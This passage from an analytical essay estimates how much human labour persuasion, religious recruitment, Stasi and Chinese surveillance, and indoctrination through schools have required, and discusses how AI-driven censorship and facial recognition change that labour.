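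That gap exaggerates how much labour a friend saved. Someone who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is probably interested already, and the friend may have spent months getting them that far, time that the missionaries' records didn't include. *Networks and Religion* (2014), a blog post on the study, describes instructions telling ordinary Mormons to befriend outsiders first and to downplay or avoid religion while doing so. It quotes Stark and Bainbridge's conclusion that these members, rather than the missionaries, did most of the recruiting.

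Other movements show much the same pattern. In a review article also titled *Networks and Religion*, Everton cites a study of the global Salafi jihad in which 83% of members had joined through a social tie. The Hare Krishnas were an exception. They had to recruit strangers because they required members to cut all ties outside the group.

Personal ties also affected how many people stayed. Stark and Bainbridge studied a doomsday group that had formed mainly among relatives. Only 14% of the leaders' direct kin left, compared with 25% of those related to the leaders' kin and two-thirds of those with no relatives in the group. To end up with the same number of lasting members, a recruiter would have had to bring in about two and a half times as many people without relatives in the group as direct kin of the leaders.

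### Hours per baptism

The Jehovah's Witnesses and the Latter-day Saints are among the few movements that have published enough data to calculate the labour per convert directly. This section uses their figures for that reason, and does not imply that either movement is a cult.

The Jehovah's Witnesses' *2023 Grand Totals* list 1,791,490,713 hours of preaching and 269,517 baptisms in the year to August 2023, or 6,647 hours per baptism. An average of 8.6 million Witnesses preached each month, for about four hours a week each, which works out to one baptism a year for every 32 preachers.

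This ratio is distorted by baptisms of members' children, who did not join because of door-to-door preaching. If half of those baptised were members' children, the preaching took about 13,300 hours per outsider. Departures and deaths also increase the hours needed for growth. The average number of active preachers rose by only 110,059 over the previous year, or about 16,300 hours of preaching for each one added. But Witnesses regard preaching as a religious duty, and would presumably do a lot of it even if it converted nobody.

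The number of hours per baptism also changes sharply from year to year. It was 10,318 in the Jehovah's Witnesses' *2022 Grand Totals*, which cover a year when the pandemic had replaced visits with letters and telephone calls. The next year, hours rose by 19% and baptisms by 85%. Some of those baptisms had probably been delayed, but the return to in-person visits may also have helped.

In late 2023, the Jehovah's Witnesses stopped asking most members to record their preaching hours (Fortune, 2023), so the number of hours per baptism can no longer be calculated. The Jehovah's Witnesses' *2024 Grand Totals* lists 296,267 baptisms but no hours. There were about thirty preachers for each baptism that year, and the *2025 Grand Totals* gives almost the same ratio.

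The Latter-day Saints count converts separately from members' children, which removes most of the distortion caused by treating those children as recruits. Their statistical report for 2023 lists 251,763 convert baptisms and 67,871 full-time teaching missionaries, or 3.7 converts per missionary. If a missionary works sixty hours a week for fifty weeks, each convert takes about 810 hours of missionary work, plus any time ordinary members spend.

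Recruitment was sometimes much faster. *The Basis of Mormon Success* (Stark, 1998) describes a small party of missionaries who landed in Liverpool in 1837 and had baptised several hundred people by the end of the year. Even if ten missionaries had worked sixty hours a week for six months and baptised only 200 people, each baptism would have taken 78 hours. Stark attributes their success to conditions in Britain, where most people were extremely poor, the established churches charged rent for pews, and the Mormons offered free seats and a realistic hope of emigrating to America.

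Stark also describes a church that had too few people to support converts after baptism. In much of Latin America in the 1990s, its mission leaders were trying to slow conversions because local congregations could not cope with so many newcomers who knew little about the faith.

In the table, "est." marks figures that depend on assumed working hours.

| Case | Hours per convert | Work left out |
|---|---|---|
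| Miss Lee's first five converts | 800 (est.) | Help from the converts themselves |
| The next fifteen, to mid-1963 | 1,200 (est.) | Help from newer members |
| London workshops, 1979 | 320 per joiner; 800 per member after two years (est.) | Street work, lecturers, later workshops |
| Jehovah's Witnesses, 2023 | 6,647 | Teaching at home and in congregations |
| Latter-day Saints, 2023 | 810 (est.) | Friendship and teaching by ordinary members |
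| Mormon mission to Britain, 1837 | Under 80 (est.) | Preaching by British converts |

The Witnesses' figure is so much higher partly because it counts the spare-time preaching of nearly every member, while the Mormon figure counts only the work of full-time missionaries, so a Witness convert does not necessarily take eight times as much persuading.

### Coercion or choice

Scholars have argued since the 1970s over what all this work did to the people who joined. By 1978, parents were already paying "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children from new religious movements and hold them until they renounced their faith. In November of that year, more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana, many of them by drinking cyanide. The dispute then became much more heated, and the idea that new religious movements brainwashed people won far more sympathy.

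In *Religious Movements*, a review of the research, Barker (1986) found that scholars disagreed about mind control largely along professional lines. Those who saw recruits as victims of it tended to be psychologists or psychiatrists, and generally followed Lifton's work on thought reform. Most sociologists rejected the idea. Barker noted that its supporters had rarely studied current members and relied heavily on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Members who had left on their own were considerably less hostile to the movements than those who had been deprogrammed.

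The sociologist David Bromley raised another objection, which appears in the Cult Education Institute's *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*. He thought it implausible that groups with very different origins and leaders had all discovered the same psychological technique at almost the same moment.

Barker's figures contradict what deprogrammers told parents, that the techniques were almost irresistible and that only force could reverse them. Nine in ten guests resisted, and most joiners later left without help. Parents who paid to have their children kidnapped were trying to end memberships that would probably have ended anyway, and some of the children returned to the movement more fanatical than before.

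Defenders of the brainwashing thesis reply that a technique can be powerful without working on everyone. This is reasonable, since 4% is a high yield for a weekend at which people are asked to give up their jobs and homes. Some also think "brainwashing" better describes how groups keep members than how they recruit them. High turnover is evidence against that version too, at least for the Unification Church, although people who left quickly reveal little about the pressure on those who stayed for ten years.

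The anthropologist Geri-Ann Galanti, who wrote *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), spent a weekend at Camp K under an assumed identity, expecting to see brainwashing. She did not find the techniques she had expected, but the ordinary socialising affected her more than she had thought possible. Barker concluded that joining was much closer to rational choice than to irresistible brainwashing. The choice was not always informed, however. Sexton, citing Barker's book, reports that 18% of American members realised only after joining that it was Moon's church.

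Neither side could show how much the workshop contributed, because nobody had a comparison group. Barker knew that about 10% of guests joined, but not how many of the same people would have joined after reading a pamphlet or having two dinners with a member. If nearly as many would have joined, most of the 800 hours went into finding the few people who were already open to joining, and a quicker way to find them would have saved most of the work. If hardly any would have joined, the hours of company changed the guests who did, and a substitute for the recruiter would have to provide friendship as well as arguments.

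## How many people does it take to watch a population, and can AI do their work?

Watching someone takes far less labour than befriending or reforming them, but a state that wants to watch everyone has to do it millions of times. East Germany built one of the densest surveillance networks in history. By 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 to 17 million people. That was about one for every 180 inhabitants, a far higher proportion than in Romania.

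### What the Stasi's people did

Only some of the 91,000 spent their days spying. The Bundesarchiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook on the ministry, lists separate departments for opening mail, tapping telephones, tailing and arresting suspects, interrogating them, running detention centres and controlling the border. The Stasi also had its own guards regiment and university. DW's *Stasi* (2025) describes a book for which the historian Philipp Springer found photographs of the staff at work, including a man at a copying machine, a woman in a kitchen and a hand reaching into a box of index cards. The ministry demanded political loyalty from all its staff, even those in the kitchen, which must have made them harder to recruit than ordinary typists and cooks.

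Informants gathered much of the Stasi's information. They kept their ordinary jobs and friendships, reported on the people around them, and regularly met an officer in secret. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch write in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2019) that officers chose whom to approach and generally turned volunteers away. Some agreed to inform out of conviction and others for personal advantage, and the Stasi rarely had to force anyone. Informants' reports covered everything from organised opposition to private remarks, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection. The Stasi also occasionally told informants to influence someone directly.

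Historians disagree about how many informants the Stasi had. The usual figure for 1989 is 189,000, but Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued in a 2013 book for about 109,000. The German government explained the gap in *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2013), its answer to a parliamentary question. The Stasi itself counted 109,281 informants at the end of 1988, but left out about 33,000 "societal collaborators", who were publicly loyal citizens, and about 30,000 people listed as providing rooms, addresses or telephones for secret contacts. The higher figure includes both groups and adds some 15,000 informants of the foreign intelligence service, who may already have been in the Stasi's count.

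The BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files, then checked what the people in the two disputed groups had done. According to its *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014), 245 of 502 usable files on meeting places and similar cover involved no specially recruited informant. Of the other 257, only 71 showed that the person had also delivered reports. The agency also read the files of 144 societal collaborators in the Nordhausen area. Thirteen files contained no reports, 51 people had reported only on matters at work, and 43 had also reported on life outside work.

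The sample of meeting places may be skewed, because Stasi officers could easily have destroyed files on real informants in late 1989. The agency kept both groups in the total but warned that many files on supposedly active informants of every kind had gone untouched for long periods. East Germany therefore had between one informant for every 150 inhabitants and one for every 90, and an unknown share of them were inactive.

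Informants cost little in wages, but they needed paid officers to run them. The department that watched the churches, the arts and the political opposition had more than 200 such officers for just over 1,500 informants, or about seven informants each, according to the Stasi-Mediathek. The department that watched the armed forces had about 1,100 posts for these officers and, according to the same source, 22,585 informants in 1987, or about twenty per officer. At those rates, the Stasi's 189,000 informants would have needed between 9,500 and 27,000 officers, at most three in ten of its full-time staff.

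Listening to telephone calls took little of the Stasi's labour. Lichter and colleagues estimate that the Stasi bugged two million conversations. If each lasted ten minutes and took another forty to write up, the work came to about 1.7 million hours. Even if it all fell in a single year, about 830 people could have done it, less than 1% of the staff. Automatic transcription would have saved few jobs, but it would have let the Stasi listen to far more calls.

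Reading everything was a bigger job. DW reports that more than 111 kilometres of files survive. If a metre of shelf holds 8,000 sheets, someone reading one sheet a minute would need about 7,400 working years to read them all.

### The lasting harm

Lichter and colleagues studied how this surveillance affected people after the East German state had gone. They couldn't simply compare heavily and lightly watched counties, because the Stasi may have recruited more informants in places that already differed in other ways. Instead, they compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. The central government in Berlin decided almost everything, but the Stasi's district offices decided how to watch their own territory, so two such counties could be much alike and still have different numbers of informants.

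Lichter and colleagues compared such neighbours. They also predicted each county's density of informants from the average in the rest of its district, so that purely local reasons for recruiting would not distort the result. They used a household survey that first interviewed East Germans in June 1990, and followed those people for up to twenty years. They grouped people by where they had lived just before the Wall fell.

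The study mainly compares counties whose density of active informants differed by one standard deviation, or about fourteen per 10,000 inhabitants. People from the more heavily watched county trusted strangers less, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and were more inclined to retaliate against unkind treatment. They earned 84 euros a month less and were unemployed for about five more days a year, or 1.4% of their time. They were also less involved in politics.

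Siegloch cautions in ZEW's *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages* that the Stasi cannot explain the whole economic gap between East and West, and says its effects are shrinking with each generation. But a comparison between counties leaves out any harm the Stasi did equally everywhere.

The Stasi probably damaged trust partly by using friends and colleagues as informants. It is unknown whether a machine that reads messages would do the same damage. Either way, people who withdraw from politics may suit a ruler who wants obedience, but they are of little use to one who wants believers.

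### China's informants and watch lists

China has about 85 times as many people as East Germany had, but far fewer secret police per person. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei pieces together how China's surveillance system works, largely from yearbooks that county governments publish. He gives his main figures in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024).

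Pei estimates that China would have about 8.5 million secret police if they made up the same share of the population as in East Germany. It has only about 2 million uniformed police in total. The Communist Party manages with so few because it spreads the work across universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies, and because it can recruit many informants, mostly without pay. Pei estimates that informants make up 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, not counting the more specialised informants whom the police recruit.

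East Germany's share was also between 0.7% and 1.1%, depending on the estimate. The match is partly luck, since the estimates are rough and the two countries' informants did somewhat different work. Still, three decades of new technology do not seem to have greatly reduced the number of informants a one-party state wants.

China's authorities keep two large watch lists, which Pei estimates cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people in total, slightly under 1% of the population. The lists include people who repeatedly petition the government, members of groups it calls cults, former soldiers and members of ethnic minorities. Local officials and informants do most of the checking on where these people are. They watch more closely around "sensitive dates", such as the annual session of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. At these times, local authorities may assign a team of five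 to one important target.

A team of five is about what it takes to watch someone day and night. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so keeping one pair of eyes on a target takes

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 full-time watchers.

To watch one person around the clock, four people would each have to work 42 hours a week. Five people working 40 hours each would have 32 hours a week between them to spare for illness, handovers and days off. Harari estimated two agents for every Romanian, but each agent would have had to work 84 hours a week. If all 91,000 of the Stasi's full-time staff had done nothing but follow people, they could have kept fewer than 22,000 people under constant watch, or about one East German in 760.

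China could not watch everyone on its lists this way either. Assigning five people to each target would take 36 to 64 million watchers, several times its number of informants. Close watching therefore has to be rare or brief, and labour does seem to limit this kind of surveillance. Pei told China Leadership Monitor that the system works fairly well while the number of targets is small, but could be overwhelmed if a long economic slump drove another 1% of the population into protest or other trouble.

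He concludes that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on labour and organisation, although technology has helped a great deal. He admits that outsiders know little about how the technology works, because nearly all the reporting on it relies on records of equipment that governments have bought. He has much better evidence about the people than about the technology, so he may underrate the technology.

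### Which tasks AI takes over

Phones and credit cards had already automated most surveillance of where people go and whom they meet, but spying on what they say still required a person to listen. Schneier's *AI and Spying* describes what changes when a machine can listen instead.

Language models can summarise an hour-long meeting in a page, sort millions of conversations by topic and list who is talking about what. They can also search stored conversations, so an official could ask who told a suspect to do something, or who is planning to attend a protest, and get answers about people nobody had thought to watch. An informant in 1985 could report only what he had heard and remembered, usually about people he already knew. Schneier adds that searching for people who give similar instructions to a group, and then for those who pass them on, would reveal how an organisation works.

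| Task | Who did it in East Germany | What AI can do | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following movements | Officers on foot or in vehicles | Match faces and analyse phone locations | Finding those who hide their faces and leave their phones behind |
| Listening to calls | Officers and typists | Transcribe, summarise and search | Acting on what it finds |
| Reading letters and posts | Mail inspectors | Read everything, then flag or delete | Setting the rules and settling unclear cases |
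| Reporting on friends | Informants | Read the messages friends send | Hearing what friends say in person, and influencing them |

In China, AI has taken over much of the work of reading posts for internet censorship. Law (2026), a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, describes the change in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, an essay for a Carnegie Endowment series. At first, government agencies and internet companies employed people to read posts and delete the offending ones. By 2023 China had more than a billion internet users, far too many for human reviewers to keep up with, and platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin adopted AI that scans text, pictures and video as people post them.

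Censorship reaches private messages too. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, microphones caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Posts about "150 years old" multiplied on Chinese platforms and then disappeared. One WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality. The message appeared on the sender's computer but vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague. The Stasi would have needed an informant in the office to learn of such a joke, and even then could not have stopped the colleague from hearing it.

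People still make the final decision in ambiguous cases, according to Law. He cites a report by InterSecLab that found the same division of labour in leaked documents about the censorship and surveillance systems China exports. In those systems, AI marks users or internet traffic as suspicious, and human analysts then review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do.

Part of this human work will probably shrink, because language models are getting better at tasks such as decoding puns on a leader's name. But someone also has to decide what the Party wants to ban. The conversation about living to 150 went out on a live broadcast, and officials only later decided to ban mention of it, so no model could have learned that rule beforehand. This work needs very few people, though, because a handful of officials can make a rule for a billion users.

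It is unclear whether AI has made the whole system cheaper. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1.19 trillion. He expects spending to stay high because human reviewers will still be needed.

### Facial recognition and the police

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence on labour. It matches Chinese police forces' contracts for facial recognition with records of local protests and other unrest since the early 2010s. After a quarter with more unrest, police forces bought more facial recognition. A year after buying it, they were hiring significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs rather than patrols. This is consistent with the software replacing officers who look for faces in the street and creating work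 for those who analyse its results. The finding is about new recruits, so it does not show that the forces became smaller.

It was harder to tell whether the technology reduced unrest, because the places with the most unrest also bought the most facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the fact that when unrest breaks out somewhere in China, local weather such as rain and thunder affects whether it also breaks out elsewhere. They could then test whether the same weather, when favourable to unrest, led to less of it in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition.

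A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of facial recognition cut the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by about half, but cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest. AI bought by other government agencies made no significant difference, so the result probably does not just reflect a better-run local government.

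The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is significant only at the 10% level. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. But their result for cameras fits the idea that the need for human labour limited surveillance. Cameras produce far more footage than officers can watch, and they seem to have become useful against protest only when software could analyse it too. Fewer protests suggest that people complied outwardly, but do not show that their beliefs changed.

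### The work that false alarms create

Even a low error rate produces many mistakes when an automatic system checks a large population. Suppose a system checks all 1.4 billion people in China for signs of disloyalty and wrongly flags 1% of those who are loyal. It would raise about 14 million false alarms. If each took an hour to check, 7,000 officials working 2,000 hours a year could check them all in a year. A country with 2 million police could manage that. But assigning five people to watch each person wrongly flagged would take about 70 million people.

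| Share of loyal people wrongly flagged | False alarms | One-hour checks | Five-person watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 million | 7,000 person-years | 70 million people |
| 0.1% | 1.4 million | 700 person-years | 7 million people |
| 0.01% | 140,000 | 70 person-years | 700,000 people |

Most of the flags would be wrong even if the system rarely missed a real opponent. Say that one person in 10,000, or 140,000 in all, is plotting against the government, and that the system catches 99% of them. The share of flagged people who really are plotters is then

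(0.99 × 140,000) ÷ (0.99 × 140,000 + 0.01 × 1,399,860,000) ≈ 1%.

Officials would have to check about a hundred people to find one plotter. The false alarms would also add about 1% of the population to the people needing attention. Pei thinks an increase that large could overwhelm the current system.

The workload also depends on how often the system runs. If it made 14 million new mistakes every day, the one-hour checks alone would take about 2.6 million person-years of work a year, more than all of China's uniformed police could supply. In practice, many of the same people would set it off repeatedly, and officials could skip those they had already cleared.

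A second AI system could do much of the checking. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms, people would have only 140,000 left to check. But this works only if the two systems make different mistakes, and two models trained on similar data may well misclassify the same joke.

A government can also act on an AI's judgments without having people check them. This lets AI run most of a censorship system with few people, because deleting a harmless message does the censor almost no harm. But detaining a harmless person takes officers and a cell, and it weakens the threat of detention, because people have less reason to obey if obedience does not protect them.

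### What cameras miss

Pei argues that surveillance still needs people because the technology has many blind spots. He told China Leadership Monitor that high-tech surveillance mainly covers what people do in public, and that they can evade it by wearing a mask or leaving their phone behind. The equipment also takes work to maintain, since facial recognition cameras need constant cleaning and data networks break down.

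Some of these blind spots are already shrinking. Evasion can itself look suspicious. One search Schneier describes looks for pairs of phones that move towards each other, switch off, and come back on an hour later while moving apart, a sign of a secret meeting. Private conversations can also be monitored when they pass through a phone, as the WeChat user discovered. Even talk at home could be monitored in future. Schneier points out that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa are always listening, although their makers do not yet save the conversations.

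Software also cannot hear a conversation in a field with no device nearby, knock on a door to see whether a petitioner is at home, or stay the night as officials did in Xinjiang. There is no good evidence yet that any government has replaced its neighbourhood informants with AI. The hiring figures from Beraja and colleagues suggest that machines have replaced some patrols, but they predate today's language models and do not cover informants.

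China has millions of informants, but that does not prove it needs them all. They cost the Party little, and asking people to inform may also bind them to the Party, so it might well keep them long after machines could do most of their reporting.

AI may matter more in countries that never had a network of informants. Pei doubts that other autocracies can match China by buying its equipment, because they cannot buy the Communist Party's reach into workplaces and neighbourhoods. He is probably right about cameras, but a government with no informants in a factory could still use AI to read the workers' messages if it can get access to their phones.

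### What watched people hide

A ruler who watches people more closely may learn less about what they think, because people may censor themselves more and make fewer honest remarks to overhear.

This also makes it harder to train the machines. Law describes what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem": the more a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent its software has to learn from. Adding posts from foreign platforms helps only partly, because people there write about politics differently. Studies that simulated adding them found that they did not make up for the missing data. People who still want to criticise the government also invent puns, euphemisms and words that sound like the banned ones. Protesters against China's Covid restrictions held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for.

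Law concludes that AI cannot censor ideas it has never encountered. This applies most to software that learns from labelled examples of banned posts. A general language model has learned from a much wider range of writing and can follow a description of what to look for, so it probably needs far fewer examples. But even a very good model cannot detect an opinion that nobody has expressed.

An invented example shows how this could work against the ruler. In a town, 1,000 people oppose the government, and 500 of them speak freely. If officials overhear one in five of those 500, they identify 100 opponents. AI then lets officials overhear everyone, but people find out and only 50 opponents still speak freely. Officials now identify those 50, half as many as before.

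A ruler who wants only compliance may be happy with that result, because 950 opponents are keeping quiet. But a ruler who wants to convert people has a problem, because officials no longer know whom to persuade or whether they have succeeded. Promising not to punish honest answers is unlikely to help. The Chinese Communist Party punished many of the people who accepted its invitation to criticise it in 1957, and such a promise would be even harder to believe from a government that stores every conversation.

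## Was a shortage of labour what kept indoctrination from spreading?

Governments reserved their most labour-intensive methods for a few groups. In China, prisoners, intellectuals and people hoping for government jobs studied full-time for months, while ordinary workers studied for one to four hours a day around their shifts. An organisation short of trained staff would behave this way, using them where they mattered most.

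Arithmetic also supports the idea. The invented example at the start assumed 500 hours of a cadre's time per target. Giving that much to each of the 630 million people in 1950s China would have taken about 158 million cadres, a quarter of the population, working full-time for a year.

The revolutionary colleges took far less of officials' time, about sixty hours per student. At that rate, 1.9 million officials could have put the whole country through a college in ten years, which doesn't look impossible for a party that made one worker in ten a propagandist. But each student also spent about 1,800 hours in discussion, thirty times as long as officials spent on them, and could not farm or run a machine during those hours. Running the colleges without officials would have saved the Party only a small part of the total working time they took up.

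Better evidence of a shortage comes from a reform of Chinese high schools. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) report in *Curriculum and Ideology* that each province switched to the new textbooks once it had trained its teachers and prepared extra materials. The first four provinces switched in 2004 and the last five in 2010, and richer provinces tended to switch earlier. Training was probably not the only cause of the delay, but a shortage of trained teachers seems to have slowed the reform. It did not limit how far the reform eventually spread, since every province except Shanghai had switched by 2010.

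Surveillance offers a similar hint, in Pei's warning that another 1% of the population needing attention could overwhelm China's watchers.

### What rulers might do if persuasion became cheap

If cost held rulers back, they should behave differently once it falls. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models this change formally, using an "elite" to represent whoever governs. In each period the elite must choose between two policies, and chance determines which one it prefers. It gains *H* if its preferred policy is adopted, which requires the support of at least half the public. The elite can pay to change the share of people who support a policy, but each further shift in opinion costs more than the last.

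In the last period, the elite will move opinion by at most Δ, the distance at which the cost equals the gain. If moving opinion by *x* costs *kx*², then

Δ = √(*H*/*k*).

When *H* = 1 and *k* = 25, Δ is 0.2, so the elite will pay to win a majority if at least 30% of the public already agree with them. If persuasion costs a quarter as much, Δ doubles to 0.4, and the elite will pay even when only 10% agree.

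In this model, a single elite never pushes opinion past an even split, however cheap persuasion becomes. The elite may want the opposite policy next year, and an evenly divided public is the cheapest to swing either way. As persuasion gets cheaper, opinion reaches that split sooner.

When two rival elites take turns in power, each may instead try to build a majority so large that the other can't afford to overturn it. In Kunievsky's simulations, this stops working once persuasion is cheap enough, and opinion drifts back towards an even split.

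The model shows what would follow if the cost of persuasion were the limit, but it is not evidence that cost was the limit. Kunievsky assumes that AI lowers this cost and does not measure by how much. The cost, *k*, covers everything that makes opinion hard to move, from a propagandist's wages to the public's stubbornness. If stubbornness accounts for most of *k*, free labour would barely lower it. The elite in the model also wants only a majority on one policy at a time, which is much less than a cadre wanted from a prisoner.

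### Plenty of labour and few converts

Chinese prisons had enough people to persuade prisoners. Cellmates argued with a prisoner all day, often for years, yet Lifton found only one clear convert among twenty-five Westerners. The Unification Church gave its London guests constant company, and nine in ten did not join.

A low success rate does not by itself rule out a shortage of labour. If one target in twenty-five converts, doubling the staff can still double the number of targets and so the number of converts. But a low success rate also means that each convert takes a lot of other resources. Lifton's one convert took decades of imprisonment in total across the group, and that time would have been no shorter even if labour had been free.

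Low success rates may also mean that recruiters mostly found people who were already open to joining. Suppose 1,000 people in a town of 100,000 would join a movement if someone approached them. Recruiters who can approach 5,000 people a year will win about 50 members a year and take twenty years to find them all. Ten times as many recruiters would find them in two years, but the movement would still stop growing at 1,000 members.

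The early Unification Church's slowing growth fits this picture, though high turnover could also explain it.

### Schools and broadcasting under the Nazis

By the 1930s, one government official could speak to millions of people by radio. If a shortage of labour had been the only limit on indoctrination, radio should have removed that limit.

Nazi Germany used radio and film heavily, along with schools and the Hitler Youth, which young Germans had to join. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), Voigtländer and Voth looked for the effects more than half a century later. They used a national survey from 1996 and 2006 that included seven questions about Jews and had 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. Respondents counted as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions: whether Jews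 had too much influence in the world, were partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploited their status as victims.

About 10% of respondents born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 3.6% of everyone else and about 4% of all respondents. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth found that people born in that decade were 5.8 percentage points more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites. Their average answer to all seven questions was also 0.35 points more hostile.

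The 1930s generation had been between six and fifteen when the war ended. The pressure on them had stopped some fifty years before the first survey, so if Nazi indoctrination caused the difference, it produced conversion and not just outward compliance. It would have created about one extra committed anti-Semite for every seventeen children, and far more converts in total than any prison or workshop did.

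Voigtländer and Voth then checked whether the effect was larger in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi Party members per head. None of these made a detectable difference, so they credit schools and youth groups by elimination. But schools and youth groups covered the whole country, so there were no towns without them to compare, and a broadcast that reached every town could have affected them all equally. Children born in the 1930s had also all lived through a war and a defeat.

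Indoctrination had more effect on children who grew up among people who were already prejudiced. In districts where anti-Semitic parties had won no votes before the First World War, the estimates imply that being born in the 1930s raised the share of committed anti-Semites by about 4 percentage points. Where those parties had won 10% of the vote, the increase was about 8 points, although the lessons were the same and the number of teachers was presumably similar.

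### New textbooks in China

The Chinese curriculum reform is a cleaner test because it changed what schools taught and little else. The government wanted the new Politics textbooks to strengthen trust in its institutions, present China as a "socialist democracy" and explain why markets need the state. Within a province, students who started high school one year used the old textbooks, and those who started the next year used the new ones.

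Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. They compared year groups on either side of the switch, and used students from provinces that did not switch at that time to allow for ordinary differences between year groups. Their equation for the attitude *y* of student *i*, who started high school in year *c* in province *p*, is

*y*ᵢ꜀ₚ = γ꜀ + δₚ + β × *New*꜀ₚ + ε.

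Here β is the effect of the new books, and *New* is 1 for students who used them and 0 for the rest. The term γ allows for differences between year groups, δ allows for differences between provinces, and ε covers everything else about the student.

The books moved students' views on government, political institutions and markets by 10 to 20% of a standard deviation in the direction the government wanted. Students trusted officials more, rated China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The books had no significant effect on national identity, and attitudes to the environment moved slightly away from what the government wanted.

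The result can also be expressed as a persuasion rate, the share of people who adopt a view among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across all the questions was 8%, and the rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of them. Earlier research put the rate for Fox News at 3 to 8%.

The students might only have learned which answers were safe to give. Several checks make this less likely. The questions did not resemble exam questions, students answered in private, and their answers varied widely. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, as it might have if the new books had simply made students more agreeable. But only about 19% of the university's undergraduates took part, and a follow-up survey of 347 who had not replied found effects in the same direction on only eight of twelve measures. The evidence on behaviour was also mixed. Students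 who had used the new books invested less in stocks and bonds but were not significantly more active in politics.

### Were teachers a limit?

Schools employ a vast number of people, which could count as evidence for or against a labour shortage, but they use very little labour per child. Suppose a teacher teaches Politics to a class of forty for two hours a week, thirty-five weeks a year, for three years. That takes 210 hours of the teacher's time, or just over five hours per student, which is less than a tenth of the official time per student in a revolutionary college.

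The new message took even less extra labour than that, because students would have had Politics lessons anyway. The reform also aimed to replace memorising with class discussion, but students reported no measurable change in how teachers taught, so the new books were apparently enough to shift opinions. A government that already runs schools for everyone can change what the schools teach without hiring a second workforce.

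A shortage of labour therefore did not stop governments from reaching children, who had to sit and listen. It may have limited how much each child changed, because a teacher with forty students cannot answer every private doubt, as a cellmate or a recruiter could. Nobody knows how much higher than 8% the persuasion rate would have been if each student had had a tutor. In a country without enough schools, the shortage can still limit how many children the government reaches, because it has to find the teachers first.

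### When people can ignore the message

Most adults are free to ignore what a government or a movement tells them. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested how much that freedom matters by giving students in Beijing a tool to get around internet censorship. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities, set aside the 331 who already used such tools, and gave 963 of the others, chosen at random, a free one for eighteen months.

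About a third of those 963 got only the tool. Just 55% of this group switched it on. By comparison, 86% of the students who won a free video-service account at the same time activated it within a week. Even among active users of the tool, fewer than 5% read foreign news regularly.

The other two-thirds also got four months of encouragement. In the first two months, they received newsletters about blocked news sites, which made no visible difference to what they read. In the next two, they could earn $2.50 for answering each of four quiz questions, with the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. They started reading the site and kept reading it after the quizzes stopped. By the end, 23% of this group paid to renew the tool.

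The reading also changed their views. Chen and Yang report that students who had both the tool and the encouragement became more pessimistic about the economy and more critical of the government. These students were also 64% more likely to consider studying abroad, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

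Fear does not seem to explain the initial lack of interest. Chen and Yang asked half the students directly whether they completely trusted the central government, and 68.9% said no. The other half said only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so nobody could tell what any one student thought of the government. The estimate from the list was 69.7%, so few students seem to have been hiding their distrust.

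The foreign news in the experiment was free and changed the minds of the students who read it, but hardly any did so unprompted. More writers would not have solved that problem. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association, but in the experiment telling them was not enough. Students did read the news when each was paid at most ten dollars, which suggests that lack of interest can be fairly cheap to overcome. People may be more or less willing to read propaganda than these students were to read news that their government disliked.

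### Are people too hard to persuade?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier believes that people resist persuasion even when they are listening. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that they check claims against what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is well informed and has their interests at heart. 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with him, sums up his view that mass persuasion "almost never leads to big changes in public opinion". His examples include medieval priests whose parishioners ignored their teaching, and Nazi propaganda, which he thinks barely affected its audience.

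The German survey partly supports Mercier. Nazi indoctrination had its largest effects where people already agreed with it, and anti-Semites were not more common where there were more radios. But indoctrination also seems to have worked, though less strongly, in places with no record of voting for anti-Semitic parties. Mercier's claim looks sounder for adults than for six-year-olds, who have fewer beliefs to check a teacher's claims against. In both school studies, most people's views did not change, which is compatible with his view that big changes are rare. But a shift of 6 or 8% can still matter a great deal to a ruler or a minority.

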